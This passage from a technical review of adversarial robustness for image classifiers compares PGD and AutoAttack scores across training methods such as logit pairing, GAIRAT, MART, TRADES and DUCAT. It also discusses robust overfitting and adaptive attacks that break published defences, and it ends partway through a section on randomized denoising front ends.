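When p is very large, q is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and every colour value moves by ε, as in FGSM. When p is 2, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so colour values with small gradients barely change. The method chooses p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. A controlled comparison under the benchmark's protocol supports the idea. With the same noisy start and consistency penalty, training collapsed in one of three runs with the FGSM step and in none with the ℓp step.

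PGD accuracy can overstate robustness even when training does not collapse. At 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari report 51.31% for ℓp-FGSM under PGD-50 with ten restarts and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference of almost 9 points. The two figures probably come from different training runs, since the clean accuracies differ (81.67% and 79.81%). For FGSM-RS, the corresponding tables give 0.00% under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack, which could hardly happen on the same networks. The comparison is cleaner under the benchmark's protocol, where ℓp-FGSM scored 51.97% under PGD-50 and 46.77% under AutoAttack, so about 5 points of the difference can be confidently attributed to the change of attack.

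Zhao and colleagues' method gives low-confidence images smaller perturbations. When the network misclassifies an attacked image, the method also changes the training label to make the network less confident in the most likely wrong class. On CIFAR-10 it scored 59.33% under PGD-50, almost 4 points more than TDAT, the earlier method it builds on. Under AutoAttack it scored 48.08% and TDAT scored 48.06%.

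When Zhao and colleagues raised the strength of the push against the likely wrong class from zero to its normal value, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 58.77% to 60.10%, while accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell slightly, from 51.02% to 50.75%. They reason that PGD moves an image away from its correct class in no particular direction, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack targets the wrong class that is easiest to reach. If so, the change to the labels made the network harder for PGD to attack but left its robustness about the same.

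## Multi-step training methods whose scores fall under stronger attacks

Networks trained against a multi-step attack rarely collapse the way FGSM-trained ones do, but several multi-step methods have dropped 20 or 30 points in robust accuracy when other researchers tested them. Plain PGD-AT usually drops three to five. The methods with large drops changed the training objective, and their developers tested them with much the same PGD attack as before.

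### Logit pairing

The early case dates from 2018, when Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed a defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). It trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to give similar logits to the clean image and its attacked version. The loss is

L(x, y) + λ · D(z(x), z(x′)),

where z(x) and z(x′) are the two sets of logits, D is a distance and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attack, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

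Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reported in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that their attack cut the released network's accuracy to 0.6% and produced the wrong class it targeted in 98.6% of cases. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the defenders' own evaluation code from 20 to 100, which already lowered accuracy significantly, and then ran their own attack for up to 1,000 steps. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released, so the 27.9% remained untested.

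Engstrom and colleagues point to two departures from the min-max objective. Logit pairing applies the classification loss to the clean image, not the attacked one, and its training attack targets a chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss. The first departure can't fully explain the fall in scores, because TRADES also applies its classification loss to clean images and has held up well. A more important difference may be that the TRADES attack maximises the same term that training then minimises. In logit pairing, the attack targets a wrong label but the penalty is on the distance between logits, so training may never include the perturbations that change the logits most.

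Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that need less computation because they run no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two different clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with all three methods and tested each network on 1,000 images. They began with a default PGD attack, then used more and larger steps, then added random restarts (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10). The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where 8/255 is usual. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

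| Dataset and training | Default PGD | More and longer steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| MNIST, PGD-AT | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
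| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

The two low-compute methods gave almost no robustness. They had filled the loss surface with local maxima, and for some images only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error. Even before any restarts, the squeezed MNIST network showed a standard warning sign, which is that a black-box attack did more damage than a gradient-based one. A single run of the black-box attack SPSA left 54.1% accuracy, while default PGD, with full access to the gradients, left 70.6%.

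Adversarial logit pairing kept a few points more robust accuracy than PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, although Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the advantage was real or came from a distorted loss surface. On Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under stronger attack. Adding the pairing penalty to full adversarial training on that dataset raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

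PGD-AT also lost more than half its CIFAR-10 score in this experiment. The default attack took ten steps of 2 levels each, which is not enough to cross the permitted range of 32 levels, so it was too weak for evaluating any of the networks at that budget.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) revisited logit squeezing a year later as a possible replacement for adversarial training. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing had 49.73% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with the margin loss, 42.36% under 100 steps and 40.94% under 1,000. The paper calls the effect of extra steps small, but accuracy fell by almost nine points. The test varied only the number of steps, whereas restarts had removed a further 34 points from the squeezed MNIST network.

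### Re-evaluated scores on CIFAR-10

Two sets of measurements let us compare the main methods. In their 2020 re-evaluation, Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack results with the scores in the original papers. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, used every method to train the same large network, a WideResNet-34-10, and ran both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives the date for each row. Much stronger networks have since appeared, but these results remain the clearest record of how much each training objective inflates a PGD score.

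| Method | Year of test | Clean accuracy | Original or PGD-20 score | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 2020 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| PGD-AT with early stopping | 2020 | 85.34 | 58 | 53.42 | 4.58 |
| TRADES (ε = 0.031) | 2020 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |
| MMA | 2020 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 41.44 | 5.74 |
| Feature scattering | 2020 | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 2020 | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 |
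| PGD-AT | 2023 | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 | 3.52 |
| TRADES | 2023 | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 | 2.48 |
| MART | 2023 | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 | 6.00 |
| GAIRAT | 2023 | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 | 20.86 |

The 2020 rows mix different networks and different original attacks, so small differences between them mean little. The 2023 rows are averages of three runs under one protocol. GAIRAT scores almost ten points higher than PGD-AT under PGD-20 but more than seven points lower under AutoAttack. Adversarial interpolation also scores higher than the original PGD-AT network under PGD and lower under AutoAttack, so choosing by PGD score would have meant picking the worse method in both cases.

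Running AutoAttack's components separately shows where the drops come from. The next table uses Croce and Hein's results for APGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes, under three losses: cross-entropy, untargeted DLR, and targeted DLR, which tries each wrong class in turn.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
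| PGD-AT with early stopping | 57.00 | 55.72 | 53.43 | 53.42 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 54.04 | 53.10 | 53.08 |
| MMA | 50.12 | 50.26 | 41.74 | 41.44 |
| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 48.96 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |

Changing the attack's loss function lowers feature scattering's score by 15.5 points, and targeting the wrong classes one by one lowers it by another 11.7. The rest of AutoAttack, including the gradient-free Square Attack, lowers it by less than one further point. Gradients were therefore enough to find nearly all of the known adversarial examples, but the gradients of the cross-entropy loss pointed in the wrong direction.

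### What the objectives change

Feature scattering trains on images from an attack that ignores the labels. The attack perturbs a whole batch of images so that the network's outputs for the batch, taken together, differ as much as possible from its outputs for the clean batch. Adversarial interpolation perturbs each image so that its internal features resemble those of another image, and adjusts the label to match. Neither attack directly searches for a misclassification, and both methods train on softened labels.

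Softened labels can't explain the whole drop, since label smoothing added only about six points to the PGD score when Ma and colleagues tried it with ordinary adversarial training. The training attacks presumably account for the rest. A network that was never trained on the perturbations most likely to cause an error is unlikely to become robust to them, even if its loss appears flat under a cross-entropy attack.

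MMA (max-margin adversarial training) gives each training image its own perturbation size and tries to push the decision boundary as far as possible from the image. Attacks using cross-entropy and the untargeted DLR loss do equally well against it, so saturation does not explain the drop in its score. Almost the entire drop appears when the attack targets each wrong class separately. One possible reason is that pushing back the nearest boundary leaves several boundaries at similar distances. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class has the highest logit, which may no longer be the class it can reach.

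MART shows a milder form of the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that a MART network kept 56.30% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 51.87% with the DLR loss. For their own method, ARoW, the figures were 56.37% and 55.17%. They conclude that MART masks its gradients and that PGD misses adversarial examples which "the other attacks easily find". This is only partly right, because Square Attack, a black-box attack, left 58.59% accuracy, more than cross-entropy APGD did, and so gave no sign of masking. The problem seems specific to the cross-entropy loss.

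MART's boosted loss may be why its score falls under stronger attacks. For a given correct-class probability, the loss's extra term, −log(1 − the largest wrong-class probability), is smallest when the wrong classes share the remaining probability evenly. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.4 on the attacked image. If one wrong class has the other 0.6, the term is 0.92. If nine wrong classes share it equally, the term is 0.07. The even split is a real improvement because the prediction is now correct, but a cross-entropy attack starting there pushes all nine classes up equally instead of concentrating on one.

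Gomes found the same pattern among networks trained with extra unlabelled images. The MART network's score fell from 62.0% under PGD to 56.5% under AutoAttack, while the score of Carmon and colleagues' network fell only from 59.0% to 57.0%.

### GAIRAT and the weighting of images

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) in a 2020 paper of the same name. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit the surroundings of every training image. A ResNet-18 easily fits all the clean images, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training it still misclassifies many of the attacked ones. They therefore concentrate the training on images close to the decision boundary.

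They estimate closeness by counting the steps of the training attack during which the network still classifies the image correctly. If κ is that count and K is the total number of steps, the loss on the attacked image gets the weight

ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

which the program then rescales so that the weights in each batch add up to 1. Take λ = 0 and K = 10. An image that the network gets wrong from the start has a weight of almost exactly 1, one that lasts five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has about 0.00005. Training nearly stops for an image as soon as it can withstand ten steps of PGD, however small its margin.

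In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a version of PGD that differed by one line. They multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the attack's cross-entropy loss, which leaves every prediction unchanged. GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 43.89%, compared with 53.76% in the original paper. The same change weakened the attack on PGD-AT, whose accuracy was 52.61%, compared with a published 46.73%. Running plain PGD for 200 small steps had barely affected GAIRAT's score, so increasing the number of steps alone would not have revealed the problem.

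Hitaj and colleagues say the scaling restores gradients that had become too weak, which seems backwards. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a small gradient works as well as a large one unless it underflows to zero, and multiplying the logits makes underflow more likely. Hitaj and colleagues cite an experiment by Croce and Hein as support, but Croce and Hein divided the logits.

The explanation suggested earlier for the network with hypersphere embedding is better. When the gaps between logits are small, enlarging them makes the attack concentrate on the nearest wrong class. GAIRAT hardly trains on images that already withstand the attack, so it plausibly leaves many of them with small gaps.

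Gomes's results also contained a warning about GAIRAT, though Gomes listed it among the networks without signs of masking. A GAIRAT network trained with extra data scored 66.5% under both one-step FGSM and 25-step PGD. The extra steps lowered the accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' network from 66.5% to 59.0%. AutoAttack lowered the GAIRAT network's accuracy to 58.5%.

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues concede that their method does less well against some other attacks, and argue that nobody can expect a defence trained on one attack to resist all of them. But the threat model allows any perturbation within the size limit, however the attacker finds it.

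Giving more weight to difficult images does not by itself inflate a score. The ARoW method of Yang and colleagues multiplies the KL term of TRADES by 2(1 − p_y(x′)), so an image counts for more when the attack nearly succeeds on it, but ARoW keeps the full classification loss on every clean image. It scored 58.38% under PGD-20 and 55.15% under AutoAttack, a drop of about three points. GAIRAT, by contrast, reduces the whole loss almost to zero on images that survive the attack.

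### Why plain PGD-AT loses so little

PGD-AT has none of these features. Its training attack tries to increase the cross-entropy loss against the true label, every image has the same weight, and training lowers the loss on the same images that the attack produced. To defeat this attack without becoming robust, the network would have to distort its loss around most training images so that a search with a random start and seven or ten steps still failed to find a high loss. FGSM training shows that a network can easily defeat a single-step attack this way. Defeating a longer search this way appears to be much harder, though nothing in the objective rules it out.

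Most of the robust accuracy that PGD-AT does lose under stronger attacks comes from the limits of an untargeted attack. The original paper for the early-stopped network reported 58%. APGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered this to 57.00%, and the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 53.43%. About one point of the drop therefore came from a better search with the same loss, and most of the rest came from targeting each wrong class separately.

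This record helps explain why Croce and colleagues found variants of PGD-AT and TRADES at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021. The leading entries kept these objectives and added extra data, early stopping and weight averaging.

### Instability in TRADES

Some TRADES training runs show larger drops than those in the table. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One run scored 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a normal difference of about four points. Another looked better during training, with 28.7% under PGD-10, but scored only 10.4% under AutoAttack, about half the first run's score.

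Li and colleagues found that such runs become more likely with smaller values of β (the weight of the KL term), smaller batches, larger learning rates and more classes. Smaller batches and larger learning rates make the weight updates noisier, and a smaller β penalizes the model less for changing its predictions when the image changes. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is relatively safe. Teymourian and colleagues, who still used TRADES as a baseline in June 2026, set β to 6 and ran ten attack steps.

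After examining the gradients, the inner attack and FOSC, the measure of how much further an attack could still raise the loss, Li and colleagues attribute the problem to gradient masking. The form of the inner attack makes this plausible. If p and q are the class probabilities on the clean and the attacked image, the derivatives with respect to the attacked image's logits are

for cross-entropy: qᵢ − 1{i = y},  for the KL term: qᵢ − pᵢ.

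The KL attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, where the predicted probabilities q almost equal the clean probabilities p, so its first direction depends on the noise. Suppose the first class is correct and the noise changes the probabilities from (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) to (0.601, 0.298, 0.101). The cross-entropy derivatives are then (−0.399, 0.298, 0.101), which push the correct class down, while the KL derivatives are (0.001, −0.002, 0.001), which push the correct class up and its main rival down.

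The KL attack can push an image toward the right answer, because the divergence it maximizes also grows when the network becomes more confident in that answer. Later steps may correct the direction. If they don't, the network trains on a harmless image instead of on perturbations within the budget that would fool it. The formula allows this, but that does not establish it as the cause of the unstable runs, since most TRADES runs use the same attack without trouble.

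In some of the unstable runs, the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack scores closed again without intervention as training continued, which suggests that gradient masking can be temporary. This led Li and colleagues to propose monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the input images whenever it exceeds a threshold. They also suggest changing the settings or retraining. The noise probably works by making the training attack less predictable, much as a noisy start does in single-step training. However, FOSC can also be zero on a network with masked gradients, in which case the noise would never be added.

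The finding still rests largely on one group's experiments. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the robustness literature combined with a testing tool, repeats the explanation and calls gradient masking a "still evolving" problem, but adds no new TRADES measurements. No independent replication or rebuttal appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

Other published runs offer a partial check. Yang and colleagues trained TRADES three times on CIFAR-100 and obtained average scores of 33.45% under PGD-20 and 29.07% under AutoAttack, with a standard error of 0.25 points for the AutoAttack score. A single run ten points below the other two would have raised that error to more than 3 points, so all three runs were normal. But three runs are too few to rule out an occasional problem. If one run in five failed, the chance of seeing no failures in three would still be 51%. Yang and colleagues also averaged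 the weights, which could hide a brief failure.

### Robust overfitting

An unstable run is most harmful when researchers use it to choose which network to publish, and adversarial training makes that choice hard to avoid. Ordinary networks usually keep their test accuracy when training continues for a long time, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then declines, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter called this robust overfitting in 2020 and recommended keeping the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, instead of the last one.

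*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reports results for both checkpoints of a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10. The table gives medians of five runs. PGD+ is a stronger attack with five random starts of 40 steps each. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the training attack when the network makes an error, or soon after.

| Method | PGD-20, best checkpoint | PGD-20, last checkpoint | PGD+, best checkpoint | PGD+, last checkpoint |
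|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.96 | 46.73 | 51.28 | 46.08 |
| FAT | 51.24 | 46.79 | 46.14 | 45.80 |
| GAIRAT | 57.81 | 53.76 | 55.61 | 50.32 |

PGD-AT's robust accuracy falls by about five points between its best and last checkpoints, while its clean accuracy changes by only 0.3 points. That drop is as large as many of the improvements claimed for new methods. Under PGD-20, GAIRAT's best checkpoint would lead PGD-AT's last one by 11 points, but the lead is only 6 or 7 points when the same type of checkpoint, best or last, is used for both methods.

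Researchers disagree about what causes the overfitting. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues observe that the number of training images that withstand the attack jumps when the learning rate falls. They argue that these easy images then dominate training, and that giving them less weight relieves the overfitting. Their weighting method, GAIRAT, lowered the error on attacked test images for a ResNet-18. Results on the larger network offer little support for their argument, since accuracy under PGD+ fell by 5.3 points between the best and last checkpoints with GAIRAT and by 5.2 with PGD-AT.

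Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reach the opposite conclusion. They rank training images by their average loss over the course of training and find that the hard ones make overfitting worse, so they recommend giving those less weight. They measure difficulty by loss, while GAIRAT measures it by attack steps, which may account for some of the disagreement. The evidence for GAIRAT is weaker because it came from PGD, an attack that overestimates the robustness of GAIRAT networks.

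### Choosing the checkpoint with a weak attack

Running AutoAttack after every epoch takes too long, so most training programs choose the best checkpoint using PGD with 10 or 20 steps. Choosing the highest apparent score favours checkpoints with a large robustness gap as well as those with high true robustness. If one checkpoint has a true accuracy of 50% and a gap of 3 points, and another has 46% and a gap of 9, the program keeps the second because its apparent score is 55% rather than 53%. This error occurs only when the gap varies between epochs, as it does in an unstable TRADES run.

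A researcher who chose between the networks from Li and colleagues' two CIFAR-100 runs by PGD-10 score would gain 4.3 points on that measure but lose 9.9 under AutoAttack. A similar problem can arise when choosing a checkpoint from a single run that recovers by itself. The PGD score is likely to peak during the masked epochs, so the rule for choosing the "best" checkpoint may pick one of those, even though the last checkpoint is sound.

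FAT appears to be an example. Its best checkpoint is 4.5 points more accurate than its last under PGD-20, but only 0.3 points more accurate under PGD+. For PGD-AT, the difference is 5.2 points under both attacks. Early stopping therefore seems to have improved FAT's resistance mainly to PGD-20.

A better rule for choosing checkpoints need not take much computation. A 100-step APGD attack with the untargeted DLR loss takes about 200 forward and backward passes per image. On 1,000 validation images, that is roughly a fifth of the computation for one epoch of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10. The standard error of each score is then about 1.6 points, which is too large to separate two good checkpoints but small enough to detect a gap of ten points or more. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks with that loss alone would have shown more than half of the difference between the cross-entropy and AutoAttack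 scores for feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. They would not have shown the drop for MMA, which appeared only under targeted attacks, so the few checkpoints that reach the final comparison also need a targeted attack.

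## Defences that pass the standard attack and fail a tailored one

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, so a defence can resist all four without being robust. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by an evaluator who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that nearly every new defence paper by then included some form of adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and wrote a new attack for each. All thirteen were weaker than reported. Developers confirmed the results for twelve of the defences and did not reply about the thirteenth.

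Most of the original papers had tried an adaptive attack, but a common mistake was to reuse one that had broken an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required.

### Building an attack for one defence

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code and guessed why the original test might have missed adversarial examples. They then wrote a loss, chose a method for maximising it, and revised both after each failed attempt. They started with plain gradient steps, added complexity only when those failed, and needed no new technique for any of the thirteen attacks.

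One defence, "The Odds are Odd", adds random noise to an image and flags the image as adversarial if its logits react unusually. It relies on adversarial examples responding to noise differently from clean images. Examples from standard attacks do respond differently: noise easily undoes those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, while those from PGD are more stable than clean images. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took a clean image x* from another class and searched for a perturbed image x′ that minimised

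‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²,

the squared distance between the two images' logits. If x* is an ordinary dog, the network classifies x′ as a dog and the noise test has little left to detect. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%. Averaging the gradient over the noise lowered it to 0%.

The loss must also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. A defence called asymmetrical adversarial training has one detector per class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. Its developers tested it with an attack meant to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once. Suppose a detector accepts scores above 0.5 and the attack can reach two misclassified images. On one, the detector for the predicted class gives 0.9 and eight others give 0.1, for a total of 1.7. On the other, all nine give 0.4, for a total of 3.6. An attack that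 maximises the total selects the second image, which the defence rejects, and misses the first, which it accepts. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked one wrong class at a time, raising only that class's logit and its detector's score, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

The original ten-step attack on the "ensemble diversity" defence stopped too early, and breaking the defence did not require a new loss function. Tripling the step size cut the defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A newer attack fooled the classifier on the remaining images.

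The table covers the eleven image classifiers for which Tramèr and colleagues give accuracies. All results are for CIFAR-10, mostly at a budget of about 8/255, though ensemble diversity used 0.01. An arrow separates the original score from the new one where both are available for the same budget.

| Defence | What it relies on | Main change to the attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Outputs that jump as the image changes | Estimate a smooth gradient from 20,000 nearby images | 50.0 → 0.16 |
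| The Odds are Odd | Detecting unusual reactions to noise | Match the logits of a clean image | 0 |
| Generative classifiers | Four loss terms per class, plus a detector | Attack the one term that matters | 1 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | A different training loss | Attack that loss directly | below 0.5 |
| Error-correcting codes | A vote among two-way classifiers | Remove steps that weaken the gradient, try every target | 57 → 5 |
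| Ensemble diversity | Several dissimilar networks | Longer and more steps, restarts | 48 → 0 |
| EMPIR | A vote among networks of different numerical precision | Average the probabilities instead of voting | 1.5 |
| Mixup inference | Blending the image with random others | Average the gradient over the blends | 57 → 43.9 |
| ME-Net | Deleting and reconstructing pixels | BPDA, averaged over the deletions | 15 |
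| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One detector per class | Attack one class at a time | 30 → 11 |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Two detection tests | Construct images that pass both | below 1 |

The other two defences were a filter against changes to a few pixels and a detector for speech recognition. Breaking the filter took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network in earlier work.

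Several of these methods add a component to adversarial training, which often does harm. The k-winners-take-all network in the table was adversarially trained, yet it lost almost all of its robustness. ME-Net combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. Mixup inference ended at 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of its adversarially trained baseline. The likely reason is that the same weak attack was used for training and testing. If the added component stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

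Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success against all thirteen does not mean that every defence fails. ME-Net trained without adversarial training, for example, kept 15% accuracy under attack even after they removed its pixel reconstruction, which suggests that the underlying network had some real robustness.

AutoAttack had also been run on four of the thirteen defences. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely. One of the two is presumably k-winners-take-all, which kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

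### A dummy class that absorbs the attack

The dummy-class networks mentioned earlier show how a defence can exploit AutoAttack's definition of success. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that different adversarially trained networks tend to fail on the same images. When they attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with four methods, more than 80% of the test images fooled either all four networks or none. They concluded that requiring a network to give an attacked cat the same label as a clean cat is too strict.

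Their method, DUCAT, doubles the number of outputs, so that each of the K real classes has a paired dummy class. If y is "cat", then y + K is "dummy cat". On CIFAR-10 the first 105 of 130 epochs are ordinary adversarial training. After that, with the default settings, each image x and its attacked version x′ contribute the loss

½ · [−0.75 · log p_y(x) − 0.25 · log p_(y+K)(x)] + ½ · [−log p_(y+K)(x′)].

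The clean cat image should get probability 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dummy cat", while the attacked cat image should get probability 1 for "dummy cat". When the network is in use, separate code converts every "dummy cat" prediction back to "cat".

Adding DUCAT to PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. DUCAT appeared to avoid the usual trade-off between the two.

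An ordinary attack only has to make the margin negative. Against DUCAT, the attacker has to satisfy

max(z_y, z_(y+K)) − max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of zᵢ < 0.

Suppose an attack on an image of a cat has reached logits of 3 for "dummy cat", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", with all other logits far lower. The ordinary margin is −1, which AutoAttack would treat as a success, but the final answer is still "cat". Continuing the attack does not help much, because the cross-entropy gradient mainly pushes "cat" down and "dummy cat" up. The three probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the gradient pushes "dummy cat" up more than seven times as hard as "dog".

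The dummy-aware weighted attack (DAWA) of Yu and colleagues gives both members of the pair a share of the loss:

L_DAWA = a · CE(z/Δ, y) + (1 − a) · CE(z/Δ, y+K),

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_(y+K)))).

Here Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, as in MIFPE, and the attack treats a and Δ as fixed when it computes the gradient. The weight a moves towards whichever member of the pair is higher, and c sets how sharply it moves. Yu and colleagues got the best results against this network with c at about 2.

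In the example, Δ is 1, and c = 2 gives a = 0.12. The derivatives are then about 0.13 for "cat", −0.22 for "dummy cat" and 0.09 for "dog". The attack now pushes "dummy cat" down and "dog" up. It also pushes "cat" up a little, but if "cat" rises, so does a, and the attack starts to push "cat" down. A simpler loss, −log(p_y + p_(y+K)), would push both "cat" and "dummy cat" down from the start. Yu and colleagues do not compare it with the weighted loss, so the weighting may be more complicated than breaking the defence requires.

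DAWA needed only three steps to reduce accuracy below AutoAttack's final score. DAWA-mt, the longer version, also targets each wrong class in turn. The paper has two sets of results for what it describes as the same defence, PGD-AT with DUCAT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one in the main results table and the other in a chart caption.

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy in the main table | Accuracy in the caption |
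|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 62.71 | 60.64 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 73.03 | 71.72 |
| MIFPE | 100 | 65.14 | 63.10 |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 58.61 | 56.80 |
| DAWA | 100 | 32.01 | 35.60 |
| DAWA-mt | 1,000 | 29.52 | 26.42 |

Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The PGD and AutoAttack scores in the main table exactly match the three-run averages that Wang and colleagues published, so they were probably copied. The caption may describe a single network. The drop from AutoAttack to DAWA-mt is similar in both sets, at about 29 points in the first and 30 in the second.

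A comparison with the same training methods without dummy classes is more informative. Consistency-AT is adversarial training with an added penalty when predictions differ between altered copies of an image, such as different crops.

| Dataset and base method | Base method, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, DAWA-mt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
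| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 25.02 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

In all six cases, dummy classes seem to have made the network less robust. There is still a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, the network gained about 6 points of clean accuracy and lost about 17 points of robust accuracy. The training attack may have failed in the same way as AutoAttack. Once "dummy cat" becomes the easiest wrong answer to reach, the attack mostly produces images that lead there, and the network trains on few images that lead to "dog". On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack showed gains of only 0.2 to 2.4 points, so even an unremarkable score can greatly overstate robustness.

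Wang and colleagues anticipated that an attacker might try to bypass the dummy classes. They argue that a white-box attacker need not know about the conversion step, because it lies outside the network, and that a defender could shuffle the order of the dummy classes. But keeping these details secret departs from the usual white-box threat model. The network is also trained to give a clean image of a cat a probability of 0.25 for "dummy cat", so an attacker could probably find that pairing by checking the second-highest output on a few clean cat images.

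They also ran an adaptive test, PGD-10 aimed at a randomly chosen class. The DUCAT network scored 70.23% when the target was a real class and 70.77% when it was a dummy class. They concluded that targeted attacks were the smaller threat, because both scores were higher than the network's 65.10% under ordinary PGD-10. However, an attack with a single random target is very weak. The plain PGD-AT network, which DUCAT was supposed to improve, scored 73.02% under it and 51.81% under ordinary PGD-10. Comparing the two networks is more useful, and DUCAT's 70.23% with a real target class was lower than the plain network's 73.02%.

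The results at larger budgets were another hint that AutoAttack was failing against DUCAT. At 32/255, plain PGD-AT had 0.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and the DUCAT version had 6.74%. Accuracy that declines unusually slowly as the budget grows is one of the standard signs of a failing attack, though Wang and colleagues took the result as evidence that the defence generalises to unfamiliar attacks.

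### Misleading gradients behind a random choice

AutoAttack includes Square Attack to guard against misleading gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a simple way to defeat the gradient-based attacks and Square Attack together.

One defence puts a small denoising network, the front end, before an existing classifier. Only the front end is trained, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and at a learning rate of around one millionth. It barely changes the image, so clean accuracy stays the same. The front end is differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients pass through. The final defence has three such models and picks one at random for every prediction and every gradient computation.

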